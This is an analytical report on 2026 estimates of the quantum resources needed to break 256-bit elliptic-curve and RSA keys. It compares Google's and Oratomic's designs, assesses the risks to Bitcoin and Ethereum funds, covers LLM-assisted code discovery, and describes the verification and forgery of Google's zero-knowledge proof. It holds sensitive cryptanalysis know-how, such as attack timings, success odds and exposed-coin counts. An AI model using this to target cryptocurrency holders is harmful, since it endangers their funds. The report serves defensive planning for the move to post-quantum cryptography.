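Babbush and colleagues used nine minutes for the rest of their analysis because they thought a machine with 1,450 logical qubits would not be much harder to build than one with 1,200. They expect the time to fall further. Their circuits take longer in order to use fewer qubits, and the team estimates that a machine with twice as many qubits could run twice as fast. Several prepared machines could also divide the work on one key. The paper cites a calculation in which 11 machines finish about 6.5 times as fast as one.

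### What "20-fold" compares

Google announced a roughly 20-fold reduction in the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The earlier estimate, about 9 million, comes from *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key* (Litinski, 2023). Babbush and colleagues describe it as an estimate for a photonic machine, whereas Google's is for superconducting qubits.

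Litinski measured the photonic versions of his design by how quickly they generate small groups of linked photons, not by their number of qubits. His figure of 9.4 million qubits is for superconducting circuits or trapped ions with links only between neighbours. With long-range links, the figure falls to 6.9 million. Google's comparison is therefore between more similar machines than its description suggests, since both use surface codes and links only between neighbours. Compared with the long-range version, the reduction is about 14-fold.

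Better circuits account for only part of the reduction. Litinski allowed 3,000 logical qubits for the data, a deliberate overestimate, and doubled this to leave room for operations. Google's circuits need at most 1,500 for the data, and the rest of the saving comes from packing the logical qubits into fewer physical ones.

Google's machine is also faster. Litinski's version with neighbour links would take 3.8 hours per key on superconducting qubits, largely because he allowed 112 microseconds for each Toffoli gate, compared with Google's 15. He calculated that one key would take at most 36 minutes if the control system were the only bottleneck. He allowed two reaction times per gate in that calculation, while Google allows one and a half, so Google's timing is somewhat more optimistic but comparable.

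Litinski had also described a machine that could compute a key about every ten minutes. It needed 6.9 million qubits and long-range links, and he knew of no concrete proposal for building such links with superconducting qubits. Google estimated a similar time for a much smaller machine with links only between neighbouring qubits.

Babbush and colleagues also report a roughly tenfold improvement in the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. This product measures the size of the computation independently of the hardware, and it largely determines how much error correction the machine needs. The 20-fold figure measures only the size of the machine, not its running time. The two improvements overlap, so they can't be multiplied into a 200-fold improvement.

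The tenfold figure looks high. Litinski's circuit uses 3,000 logical qubits and about 200 million gates for a single key, and multiplying the two gives 600 billion. The products for Google's two circuits are about 108 billion and 102 billion, so the improvement on these rounded figures is nearly sixfold. PQShield lists a lower gate count for Litinski, 109 million, but that is the count per key when the machine reuses the first half of the algorithm for other keys. Google's comparison is for a single key.

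### Payments in transit and exposed keys

The threat a quantum computer poses to a cryptocurrency depends partly on how quickly it can break a key. Some public keys have been visible for years, and a machine that takes days or weeks could still break them. Others become visible only when their owner makes a payment, and are useful to a thief only until the network records that payment. Babbush and colleagues call an attack on a long-exposed key an "at-rest" attack and an attack on a payment in transit an "on-spend" attack.

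Babbush and colleagues expect the first fast-clock machines to threaten both kinds of key at about the same time. To run faster, a quantum computer must produce magic states faster, and on fast hardware this takes relatively few extra qubits. They calculated that performing 70 million Toffoli gates in nine minutes would use about half a million magic states per second. Making each one takes 50,000 qubit-rounds (the number of qubits multiplied by the number of rounds of error checking). If a round lasts 1 microsecond, 25,000 physical qubits could produce magic states at that rate, which is 5% of a machine with half a million qubits. A fast-clock machine large enough to break a key would therefore probably be fast enough to threaten a payment.

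On a slow-clock machine, each round takes 100 microseconds or more, so maintaining the same supply would take at least 2.5 million physical qubits, far more than the machine would need if it could take longer to run. Builders would probably reach the smaller size first, so the first slow-clock machines would threaten only keys that stay exposed for a long time.

This calculation appears to overstate the supply needed by a factor of two, because the machine completes half of the 70 million gates during its preparation. Correcting this would not change the hundredfold difference between the two kinds of hardware. A more efficient way of making magic states on slow hardware would weaken the argument more, and Babbush and colleagues accept that someone may find one.

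For slow-clock machines, Google's researchers used a simplified model in which the supply of magic states limits the computation's speed. In this model, breaking one key takes about 14 hours if 200,000 qubits make these states, or about 12 days if 10,000 do. The researchers describe only their fast-clock figure as a rigorous estimate.

No one knows whether a fast-clock or a slow-clock machine will arrive first. Google and IBM are building fast-clock machines with superconducting qubits, and PsiQuantum is building one with photons. IonQ and Quantinuum are building slow-clock machines with trapped ions, and QuEra is building one with neutral atoms. Babbush and colleagues advise cryptocurrency communities to plan for both. If a slow-clock machine came first, users could protect themselves for a while by keeping their public keys hidden until they make a payment, but this would not be enough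 against a fast-clock machine.

They also warn against waiting for a quantum computer to break a short key as an early sign. Progress depends on overcoming particular engineering barriers, so once builders overcome them, a 256-bit key may be broken soon after a 32-bit one.

### The odds against a Bitcoin payment

Bitcoin records payments in batches called blocks, which arrive at random intervals averaging ten minutes. A machine that takes nine minutes would finish before the next block only if no block arrived in that time. If the average interval is *T* minutes, the chance that no block arrives within *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*T*). For *t* = 9 and *T* = 10, this is e^(−0.9), or just under 41%, which is the success rate that Babbush and colleagues report.

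The figure depends on idealised conditions. Babbush and colleagues assume that the payment needs only one signature, that the attacker learns the public key almost immediately, and that a forged payment always replaces the real one if it is ready in time, all of which favour the attacker. They also assume that the network is not congested, which favours the owner, because a payment on a busy network may wait much longer than ten minutes.

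*Quantum Horizon* (2026), an evaluation of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, treats 41% as a best case for the attacker and puts a realistic success rate nearer 30%. Google's slower circuit gives about the same result even under ideal conditions, because the formula yields 30% for a 12-minute wait. Faster circuits would raise the odds above 50% if they cut the wait to less than about seven minutes. Babbush and colleagues think that if breaking a key took half an hour or more, an owner could probably protect a payment by offering a high enough fee for quick processing.

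Payments in transit are much safer on cryptocurrencies with shorter intervals between blocks. The same nine-minute machine would have an estimated success rate of below 3% against Litecoin, which averages 2.5 minutes between blocks, less than one in 1,300 against Zcash (75 seconds), and less than one in 8,000 against Dogecoin (one minute).

Bitcoin mining faces no comparable threat. Miners compete to solve puzzles by trial and error, and a quantum method called Grover's algorithm could in theory reduce the number of attempts. But error correction cancels nearly all that advantage, and the method gains little from running on many machines in parallel. Babbush and colleagues calculated that even a quantum miner with impossibly fast hardware would be hundreds of times slower than a popular specialised mining machine.

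### Coins with exposed keys

About 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of those in existence, are held under public keys that anyone can already read on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public record of payments. Either a fast-clock or a slow-clock machine could eventually break these keys.

Some public keys are visible because of the type of address. Bitcoin's earliest addresses recorded the public key, and they still hold about 1.7 million bitcoin. Later addresses recorded only a hash, a short fingerprint from which no one can practically work out the key. The Taproot upgrade of 2021 introduced a type of address that shows the key again, which Babbush and colleagues call a step backwards for quantum security.

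Other keys are visible because their owners reused an address. A payment from a hashed address reveals its public key, which exposes any bitcoin left there or sent there later. Large exchanges often reuse addresses because a fixed one is convenient for customers and makes it easier to prove what the exchange holds.

The count of 6.9 million is approximate. For addresses with more complicated spending rules, Babbush and colleagues assumed that an exposed key is always enough to take the coins, which they say may occasionally be wrong. The count also relies on blockchain data, so it can miss keys that owners have revealed elsewhere, for example to an app that tracks their investments.

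Owners who still have their private keys can move their coins to safer addresses, but many of the oldest coins probably have no owner who can. About 2.3 million of the exposed bitcoin have not moved for at least five years. Babbush and colleagues expect that a fast-clock quantum computer would need months to work through the earliest addresses, and a slow-clock one would need years.

Bitcoin's users disagree about what to do with these coins. They could leave the rules alone and let whoever breaks the keys take the coins, make the coins permanently unspendable after a certain date, or limit how quickly anyone can spend them. An informal poll at a 2025 meeting in San Francisco found roughly equal support for the three options. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments could legalise regulated recovery, much as the law treats sunken treasure, while advising Bitcoin's users to make the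 coins unspendable. They argue that a ban on recovery would leave the coins to criminals and hostile states.

### Ethereum and the move to new signatures

Ethereum payments in transit are less exposed than Bitcoin payments, but funds held in Ethereum accounts are more exposed than those held in Bitcoin. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and processes most payments in under a minute, so the first fast-clock machines would probably be too slow to interfere. But people tend to keep the same Ethereum account for years, and its public key becomes permanently visible once the account makes its first payment. A standard account can't change its key, so the owner has to move everything to a new account. Among the 1,000 richest accounts, those with visible keys hold about 20.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Babbush and colleagues estimate that one fast-clock machine could break all of these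 keys in less than nine days.

Some Ethereum keys control far more than the balance of their own account. Companies issue digital dollars and other assets through programs on the network, and keys held by a few administrators can change those programs or create new units. About $200 billion of such assets depend on these keys.

Ethereum also relies on about a million validators, participants who deposit ether as security and vote on new blocks. The large number of keys gives some protection, because even 20 fast-clock machines working together would take more than nine months to break the keys of two thirds of the validators. This protection would be weaker if a few large operators controlled many of the keys.

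For some systems, an attacker would need a quantum computer only once. These systems depend on a secret number that their creators destroyed after setup. A quantum computer could recover the number from public information, and anyone who had it could then exploit the system with an ordinary computer. One of Ethereum's methods for checking data has this weakness, but Bitcoin does not.

Babbush and colleagues see post-quantum signatures as the only lasting remedy. A signature in one such scheme, Falcon, takes about 1,280 bytes, compared with 64 to 73 for Bitcoin's current signatures, so fewer payments would fit in each block. Moving every coin to a new address would also take Bitcoin several months, even if the network did nothing else. The researchers think there is still enough time to switch before a capable quantum computer arrives, though the margin is shrinking.

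### RSA and other curves

Google's figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes are for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The paper contains no new estimate for breaking RSA-2048, which requires factoring a 2,048-bit number. For that task on similar hardware, the relevant estimate is still Gidney's from 2025, of just under a million qubits and about five days.

The detailed elliptic-curve figures are for secp256k1. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimates for other curves, but they expect many 256-bit curves to need resources of the same order of magnitude. P-256 is a curve of this size. Ethereum's validators use a 381-bit curve, and breaking it would require some parts of the quantum computer's memory to be 50% larger. Babbush and colleagues still expect the first machines that can break secp256k1 to be able to break this curve too.

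Longer keys would offer little lasting protection. A 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits, and the computation would take about 64 times as long. The extra qubits and time could protect payments in transit for a while, but they would do little for a key that stays exposed for a long time if builders could soon enlarge their machines.

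## Oratomic's estimate for neutral atoms

In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain and colleagues describe a range of machines for breaking an ECC-256 key. The smallest would use about 10,000 atoms and take almost three years, and the largest would use about 26,000 atoms and take 10 days. These machines would be much slower than Google's chip but far smaller, because movable atoms allow much denser error-correcting codes.

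### Why moving atoms saves qubits

A neutral-atom quantum computer holds each atom in a tightly focused laser beam called an optical tweezer. To make two atoms interact, the computer brings them close together and uses a laser pulse to excite them into a state in which they strongly affect each other. It can then move the tweezers to pair these atoms with others anywhere in the array. On a chip, each such connection would need its own permanent wiring.

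In the high-rate codes that Cain and colleagues use for storage, each error check involves ten qubits scattered across a large block, compared with at most four neighbouring qubits in the surface code. Moving atoms into position one at a time would take too long, but the connections between qubits follow a repeating pattern, equivalent to shifting a line of atoms by some number of places, so many atoms can move together.

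The smaller of the two storage codes holds 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones, and the larger holds 1,480 in 5,278. In both, the ratio of logical to physical qubits is about 28%, rounded to 30% in the paper. The larger code has distance 24. A surface code with the same distance would need 24² = 576 physical qubits per logical qubit, not counting those that perform the checks. Storing 1,480 logical qubits that way would take about 850,000 physical qubits, roughly 160 times as many as the larger code uses.

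Press accounts gave different figures for this density, with Ostrovsky reporting three atoms per logical qubit and Caltech about five. The published codes use about 3.6 atoms per logical qubit to hold the data, and the atoms that perform the checks bring this to about 4.8. The second figure already accounts for the machine using the same atoms for both kinds of check, which it runs one after the other. Including the parts of the machine that do the computing, the total is between seven and ten atoms per logical qubit.

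### Computing with a shared block

Dense storage makes the qubits harder to use. In the surface code, every logical qubit has its own patch, so the machine can work on one without disturbing the rest. In a high-rate code, more than a thousand logical qubits share the same atoms. To act on a few of them, the machine uses code surgery, which temporarily attaches a group of helper atoms to the block and runs error checks on the enlarged block. The checks measure one chosen property of the logical qubits, such as whether two of them have equal values, and leave the rest of the information intact. A suitable series of these measurements, together with magic states, can carry out any quantum computation.

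Surgery on a block of several thousand atoms is difficult to design. The number of helper atoms grows with the number of atoms in the measurement, and checking that the helpers don't weaken the code takes a lot of ordinary computing. Cain and colleagues therefore use the large block only for storage and compute in a smaller one. They present this arrangement as proof that a consistent design exists and say that it may not be the most efficient.

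Their machine has four working zones. The memory zone stores logical qubits, and the processor zone holds those in use at the current step. The operation zone provides the helper atoms for surgery, and the resource zone makes magic states for the Toffoli gates. The machine runs an algorithm in pieces small enough for the processor. For each piece, it moves the required qubits out of memory, performs the gates, and moves them back.

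A reservoir also holds spare atoms to replace those that escape from their tweezers. The published totals cover only the four working zones, so a real machine would hold more atoms.

### Three designs

The space-efficient and balanced designs both perform one gate at a time but differ in processor size. The time-efficient design performs many gates at once.

| Design | Atoms | Time for ECC-256 | Time for RSA-2048 |
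|---|---|---|---|
| Space-efficient | 9,739 or 11,033, depending on the memory code | almost 3 years | 10 to 100 times longer |
| Balanced | 11,961 or 13,255, depending on the memory code | 264 days | 10 to 100 times longer |
| Time-efficient, for ECC-256 | about 26,000 | 10 days | – |
| Time-efficient, for RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | – | 97 days |

The choice of memory code depends on the circuit. The smaller memory has room for the more compact of Google's two circuits for ECC-256. Google's other circuit and Gidney's 2025 circuit for RSA-2048 need the larger memory. The "10,000" in the paper's title refers to the space-efficient design with the smaller memory, which can break an elliptic-curve key but is too small for RSA-2048.

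The processor holds ten logical qubits in the space-efficient design and 148 in the balanced design. The larger processor and the extra helpers it needs add about 2,200 atoms, but they cut the time for each Toffoli gate to about a quarter. The extra atoms are worthwhile for anyone who wants an answer within a year, because the space-efficient design saves few atoms for how much slower it is.

The designs that use the fewest atoms are not the fastest, and no design in the paper breaks a key in days with 10,000 atoms. According to the abstract, the fast design, with 26,000 atoms, could need "just a few days", but the body of the paper gives 10 days. The abstract also names the curve P-256, although the gate counts are Google's for secp256k1. This mismatch probably matters less.

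For RSA-2048, the time-efficient design uses Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 circuit instead of Gidney's 2025 circuit. The older circuit needs more than four times as many logical qubits but fewer than half as many Toffoli gates. This is one reason the time-efficient design needs so many more atoms than the slower designs.

### Where the 264 days come from

Since the balanced design performs one gate at a time, its running time for ECC-256 is a simple product:

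19 surgery steps per gate × (2 × 20/3) rounds per step × 90 million gates × 1 millisecond per round ≈ 22.8 million seconds, or 264 days

The 90 million gates are Google's upper limit for the circuit that uses fewer qubits. The processor's code distance is 20, and each surgery step repeats the error checks about two thirds that many times. Fewer repeats would lead to more misread measurements, while more repeats would give the stored qubits more time to fail. The 1 millisecond is an assumption about future hardware.

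The figure of 19 steps per gate is an average that rests partly on guesswork. Google withheld its circuits, so Cain and colleagues used older published circuits to estimate what the gates would be used for. They assumed that 40% of the Toffoli gates belong to ordinary additions, 50% to controlled additions (which take effect only if another qubit is 1), and 10% to table lookups. These take about 25, 15 and 11 surgery steps per gate, respectively, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.1 × 11 = 18.6. Google's published gate counts imply that lookups account for 7% to 9%, close to the assumed 10%, but do not show how the remaining gates divide between the two kinds of addition.

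The machine spends much of its running time moving qubits between its memory and its processor. Adding two 256-bit numbers takes 768 logical qubits, about five times as many as the balanced design's processor can hold, so the machine has to do the addition in pieces. In an ordinary addition, 20 of the 25 steps per gate are transfers.

Table lookups take about three quarters of the time in the space-efficient design, although they are only a tenth of the gates. The processor has ten logical qubits, too few to hold the full index of a table entry, so the machine has to keep fetching parts of the index from memory. Each lookup gate therefore takes about 550 surgery steps, which raises the average for all gates to 72.

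The supply of magic states does not limit the speed of the two slower Oratomic designs. The resource zone can make ten magic states in 120 rounds of error checking, while the balanced design uses one about every 250 rounds. A larger supply would not speed up either design unless the machine could perform several gates at once. Google's simplified model of slow-clock machines, by contrast, assumes that the supply of magic states sets the speed.

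### The faster design

The time-efficient design avoids most of these transfers by computing directly in the blocks that hold the data. The 26,000-atom version also performs up to 130 Toffoli gates at the same time, and the version for RSA-2048 performs up to 1,160.

Addition shows why this could help. In pencil-and-paper addition, each column depends on the carry from the column before it. The circuits in the two slower designs work the same way, so adding two 256-bit numbers takes between 256 and 512 layers of Toffoli gates, one after another. Another well-known method combines the carries in groups and needs only about 32 layers. It uses more qubits and saves time only if the machine can perform many gates in each layer at once.

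Cain and colleagues calculated how much faster the additions would become and used that figure to approximate the speed-up of the complete computation, without working out the whole algorithm in this form. The approximation is reasonable because table lookups can become faster in a similar way. They call the results preliminary and say they did not aim to specify actual circuits for this design.

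The number of atoms is also uncertain. Performing many surgery measurements at once takes many helper atoms, and Cain and colleagues assumed twice as many helpers as there are atoms in the blocks being measured. If the ratio were three to one instead, the ECC-256 machine would grow from 26,000 atoms to 31,000 and the RSA-2048 machine from 102,000 to 130,000. An ECC-256 machine limited to 20 gates at once would need about 19,000 atoms.

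Cain and colleagues expect future improvements to reduce running time more than size. They suggest that denser codes might halve the number of atoms in the smallest design, but that much larger reductions would probably require a more compact algorithm or qubits with lower error rates. Running times could fall by another factor of ten or more if the machine performed each layer of gates in about one round of error checking instead of about 20. If atoms could also be measured and moved much faster, they think a run might take hours or even minutes. None of their three designs includes these improvements, and they say the methods still need further development.

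### Evidence for the error rates

To test the codes, Cain and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of error checking, with random errors in the gates, qubit preparation and measurements. They could only simulate physical error rates high enough for the codes to fail fairly often. At one error per thousand operations, a simulation would have taken too long to record enough failures.

Cain and colleagues extrapolated from their simulations to lower error rates. In theory, once the physical error rate *p* is low enough, the failure rate of a code with distance *d* falls in proportion to *p*^(*d*/2). Halving *p* should then cut the failure rate of the larger memory code, which has a distance of 24, about 4,000-fold. In the simulations, the failure rates of both memory codes fell even faster. The researchers started from the lowest simulated point and used the theoretical slope, without assuming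 that the steeper fall would continue. At a physical error rate of one per thousand, this gave failure rates per round of about 10⁻¹¹ for the larger memory and 10⁻¹⁰ for the smaller one.

The shallower slope makes the extrapolation more cautious, but the extrapolation still depends on the distances of the codes. Cain and colleagues have only upper limits on these distances, found by searching for small sets of errors that defeat the code. If a longer search found a smaller set, the true distance would be lower than their limit, and the failure rate would fall more slowly than they calculated.

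At a physical error rate of 0.1%, neither memory is reliable enough for an ECC-256 attack. Cain and colleagues aimed for a 90% chance of finishing the computation without a failure. The balanced design takes about 22.8 billion rounds, so its memory can fail, on average, no more than about once in 200 billion rounds. That requires a physical error rate of 0.093% with the larger memory or 0.070% with the smaller one. RSA-2048 requires slightly lower error rates.

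The 264-day estimate is for the smaller memory, so it needs the lower error rate of 0.070%. The space-efficient design, with about 10,000 atoms, would need an error rate somewhat below that, because it runs nearly four times as long and errors have more time to accumulate. Google's design tolerates an error rate of 0.1%.

These calculations approximate the whole machine's failure rate with the memory's. Cain and colleagues simulated one surgery measurement on the smaller processor, and its failure rate was within a factor of ten of the rate for the same code at rest. They expected the larger surgeries to behave similarly but left those simulations for later. If the whole machine failed ten times as often as its memory, the chance of success would drop from 90% to about 35%. On the extrapolated curves, lowering the physical error rate by about a fifth would make up for this.

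### The assumptions and the July follow-ups

The time-efficient design depends on codes with rates of 20% to 30%, which Cain and colleagues had not yet published, and on surgery that measures many logical qubits at once. Earlier researchers had constructed hundreds of simultaneous measurements for related codes but had simulated only about ten at a time. Two papers with Oratomic co-authors filled some of these gaps in July 2026.

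The first gap was the codes promised in March. In *High-rate qLDPC processors*, Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced a family that fits their description, with a rate of 20% and up to 195 logical qubits per block. Their evidence for low error rates is better than the March paper's because they simulated the codes at one error per thousand, without having to extrapolate. A block with 60 logical qubits in 300 physical ones failed once in more than 100 billion rounds. A simulated test of surgery on a block with 108 logical qubits recorded two failures in 15 billion operations.

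These results are for much smaller blocks than the memories in the March designs, and an attack on ECC-256 would need many such blocks working together. Like the March simulations, the results leave out errors that build up while atoms wait, and atoms in these machines would spend much of their time waiting for others to move.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated how long the movements would take, and their results cast doubt on the assumption of 1 millisecond per round. Current equipment steers atoms with crossed pairs of deflectors, which move whole rows and columns at once. One round of checking would take about 8 to 24 milliseconds with two such pairs, depending on the code, and about 5 to 15 milliseconds with four. Even if a future machine could steer every atom separately, a round would take about 3 to 5 milliseconds at the same movement speeds.

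The March codes require different movements, so these times do not apply to them directly. But Cain and colleagues plan to use codes with a 20% rate in the 26,000-atom machine, and every running time in their paper is proportional to the time per round. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that stronger laser beams can move atoms faster. However, halving the time for a movement takes about four times as much laser power per atom, so a machine with limited power could move fewer atoms at once.

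In the other follow-up, *Logical computation with canonical lifted product codes*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked out surgery operations for two of the March codes, the smaller memory and the balanced design's processor. They found that a machine could build up the measurements it needs from four reusable groups of helpers for the memory and two for the processor. They also designed a single fixed group, less than half the size of the block, that can measure any combination of the logical qubits it addresses. This may make it practical to compute directly in the memory, which Cain and colleagues had avoided because the surgery was too hard to design and verify.

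The results for simultaneous measurements were less favourable to the March estimate. Zheng and colleagues showed how to measure any set of separate pairs of logical qubits at once, but the helpers need three to four times as many atoms as the data. Cain and colleagues had assumed twice as many and considered a range from one to three times. Simpler sets, in which all the measurements are of the same type, need one to three times as many. The codes in these examples also hold fewer logical qubits for their size than the time-efficient design assumes. One has 36 logical qubits in 468 physical ones, and another has 112 in 952.

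Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated ten simultaneous measurements on one of their denser codes. Together, the two papers make parallel surgery more credible than it was in March. But neither describes a complete machine that performs 130 Toffoli gates at once, so the 10-day estimate remains much less certain than the 264-day estimate.

### How AI helped find the codes

The Oratomic team used large language models to search for its codes. Robert Huang, a senior author, told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms at first performed "about 1,000 times worse", which would have made the approach unworkable. Ostrovsky does not say whether the factor refers to errors, speed or the number of qubits.

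Huang then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that uses language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to improve programs. The models propose changes, and the tool keeps the versions that score best. Huang had not expected it to find anything useful. By his account, it tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results from specialised parts of the field in a new way. He thinks that without it, he and his colleagues would probably have tried a few ideas and concluded that the approach was impossible.

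The team then spent months checking the results before it was confident enough to share them. John Preskill told Ostrovsky that people were still the main drivers of the research, because they chose the questions and guided the AI towards useful answers.

Ostrovsky also wrote that the draft of the paper did not mention the use of AI in deriving its key results. That is true of the main text of the version dated 31 March but not of its appendices. According to one appendix, the team found the three memory codes and the balanced design's processor code with an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search" (an LLM is a large language model). According to another, the team found the decoder the same way. Ostrovsky may have seen an earlier draft, or may have meant only the main text.

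The appendices credit the AI with the error-correcting codes, which reduced the number of atoms, and with the decoder, the software behind the simulated error rates. The code-breaking circuits came from Google and from older papers. TIME's report describes the AI as improving "algorithms", which a reader could mistake for the code-breaking algorithm itself.

Neither appendix describes how the search worked. Both refer to a paper in preparation called *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*, and Dolev Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that the team planned to publish a separate account of its use of AI. The *Atlas* had apparently not appeared under that title by early December 2026. The two papers from July are about codes and how to compute with them, not about the search with language models. Other researchers can check the published codes because the March paper defines them in full, but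 the claims about the thousandfold improvement and about what the team would have done without AI still rest on interviews.

An independent group has since shown that this kind of search can work. In *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, Liu and Marquardt (2026) looked for smaller codes of the same general family. At each of 500 steps, a language model rewrote a program that generates codes, and the new program produced 60 candidates. A separate program scored the best candidates, and the search kept the most successful code-generating programs as starting points for later steps. The researchers also ran versions that replaced the language model with random changes or simple step-by-step improvement. With the same number of steps, the best language model did better than all of those versions.

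The search found a code that holds 121 logical qubits in 585 physical ones, and Liu and Marquardt proved that its distance is exactly 24. They knew of no published code of the same type and size that scored as well on their combined measure of density and distance. When they reran the search and scored codes by simulated failures, they got different codes. A code with half the distance and nearly the same density failed less often in a six-round test, so searching only for a large distance can miss codes that would work better on a real machine. Their results make it more plausible that a language model found codes that people would have missed, but they don't confirm Huang's account of what happened at Oratomic.

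## How Google's withheld circuits were checked, April to July 2026

In March 2026, Google published the quantum computing resources needed for its attack on elliptic-curve keys but kept the circuits secret. Outsiders could not check the gate counts by studying the design, as they usually would, so Google offered a cryptographic proof instead. In April, a security company exploited bugs in Google's software to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's. In June, a French researcher published circuits that needed nearly the same resources, which largely confirmed that Google's figures were achievable.

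### Why Google published only the costs

Researchers who estimate the resources needed for quantum attacks have usually published their circuits in full, as Google's team did for RSA-2048. Babbush and colleagues argued that this had become too risky, because a detailed design could help criminals or hostile states once a capable machine exists. They still wanted people to know how large a machine an attack would need, because cryptocurrency users who overestimate the size may wait too long to switch to post-quantum cryptography.

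They modeled their approach on responsible disclosure, a practice from software security in which someone who finds a flaw first tells whoever can fix it and publishes the details later, usually after a few months. The delay can be longer if the flaw is hard to fix, and Babbush and colleagues argued that this clearly applies to elliptic-curve cryptography. Babbush and Neven said Google also discussed the release with the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose their results in the same way.

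Publishing the numbers without evidence would have caused a different problem. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so a false claim that an attack needs few resources could do damage. Google needed to support its figures without revealing its circuit design.

### What the proof established

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Google wrote a program that tests a circuit, ran it on each of its two secret circuits, and published proofs that both had passed. Anyone can check these proofs on an ordinary computer.

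Each circuit adds two points on the curve secp256k1, a step that the full attack repeats 28 times. A quantum computer would perform this step on an enormous number of inputs at once, but an ordinary computer can simulate it for one input at a time. The test program simulated it for 9,024 random inputs and checked every answer. It generated the inputs from the contents of the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones. The program also published a digital fingerprint of the circuit, which ties the proof to one design.

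The program then confirmed that the circuits stayed within their stated limits, which were 1,175 logical qubits and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one, and 1,425 logical qubits and an average of 2.1 million Toffoli gates for the other.

If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be less than 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Even someone who kept making trivial changes to a bad circuit to get new test inputs would have no realistic chance of passing. Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gets a small share of the values wrong. An honestly designed circuit that passes this many tests probably fails on fewer than one input in a thousand.

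The proof covers only this one step. Google's total for the attack also relies on standard methods for combining the steps. The proof system uses elliptic-curve cryptography, so a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

### One step or the whole attack

Google's limits for the whole attack, including all 28 steps and their table lookups, are 70 million and 90 million Toffoli gates. Some readers have mistaken the 2 to 3 million gates in one step for the total needed to break a key.

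The mistake is easy to make because one step needs almost as many qubits as the whole attack. The machine reuses its qubits from one step to the next and needs only about 16 more to control the process. The total number of gates, however, grows with every step, because the machine has to perform them again each time.

*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) makes this mistake in its opening paragraph, which gives about 2.6 million Toffoli gates as the number needed to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. It later correctly puts a whole attack at tens of millions. Litinski's 2023 design needs about 200 million gates for a whole attack, so 2.7 million would look like a seventyfold improvement, but the real reduction is by a factor of two to three.

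### The forged proof

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used Google's checking software to produce a proof with better figures than Google's. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents the proof, which lists 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The actual circuit used about 6 million Toffoli gates and broke the rules that any quantum circuit must follow, so no quantum computer could have run it. Google's original software still accepted the proof as valid.

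Trail of Bits' forgery relied on bugs in the program that tested the circuits and counted their gates. The company did not break the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs or find a better quantum algorithm. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits said they did not affect Google's scientific claims.

The forgery showed that the proof was only as reliable as the software behind it. A count of zero gates is obviously suspicious, but a forger could have chosen believable numbers. Trail of Bits described zero-knowledge proofs as moving trust from scientific experts to programmers and cryptographers, without removing the need for it. An outsider was able to find the bugs because Google had published the test program and explained how to use it.

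### An open version of the circuits

Stronger evidence for Google's figures came about two months after its announcement, when Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Schrottenloher works at Inria, the French computer science institute, and had co-written the 2026 paper that reduced the number of logical qubits needed for the attack to about 1,100 but required far more gates.

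| Circuit | Logical qubits for one step | Toffoli gates for one step | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |
| Schrottenloher, any curve, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 3.6 million | 106 million |
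| Schrottenloher, any curve, fewer gates | 1,446 | 2.8 million | 84 million |

Schrottenloher released his code, so anyone can inspect the design, rebuild the circuits and repeat the tests. His circuits gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs. His test was less detailed than Google's because, to save time, his simulation replaced standard parts such as adders with ordinary arithmetic, while Google's program simulated every gate.

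An estimate that relied on Google's gate counts can now rely on the open circuits, which have slightly lower counts. This makes it much less important whether Google's secret circuits exist, though it doesn't prove that they do. Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, confirmed that the key ideas in both are the same.

### What the general circuits mean for P-256

The table's last two rows are for a circuit that works on any curve of this size defined over a prime field. It needs about 50% more gates than the version for secp256k1. All arithmetic on such a curve keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. The prime for secp256k1 is very close to 2²⁵⁶, which makes the remainders unusually easy to calculate, and Schrottenloher's circuits for that curve take advantage of this to use fewer gates.

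The Oratomic estimate applies Google's gate counts to P-256, a curve with a different prime. If Google's circuits also depend on the special form of secp256k1's prime, an attack on P-256 would need more gates than the Oratomic team assumed. The team's slower designs perform one gate at a time, so their running times would rise almost in proportion to the number of gates. The number of atoms would change much less, since the general circuits use the same number of logical qubits.

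The general figures may still be too high for P-256. Its prime also has a regular form, chosen to make arithmetic fast on ordinary computers, and a circuit designed for it might need fewer resources than one that works for any prime. Schrottenloher gives no separate count for P-256.

### The argument over publication

Gidney, who had co-written the Google paper that argued for withholding the circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher on 1 June and concluded, "We should just publish openly." By his account, he had intended to publish the improvement in full, but met resistance because some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace vulnerable encryption before a quantum computer arrived. He said the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he had not expected the secret to last the year.

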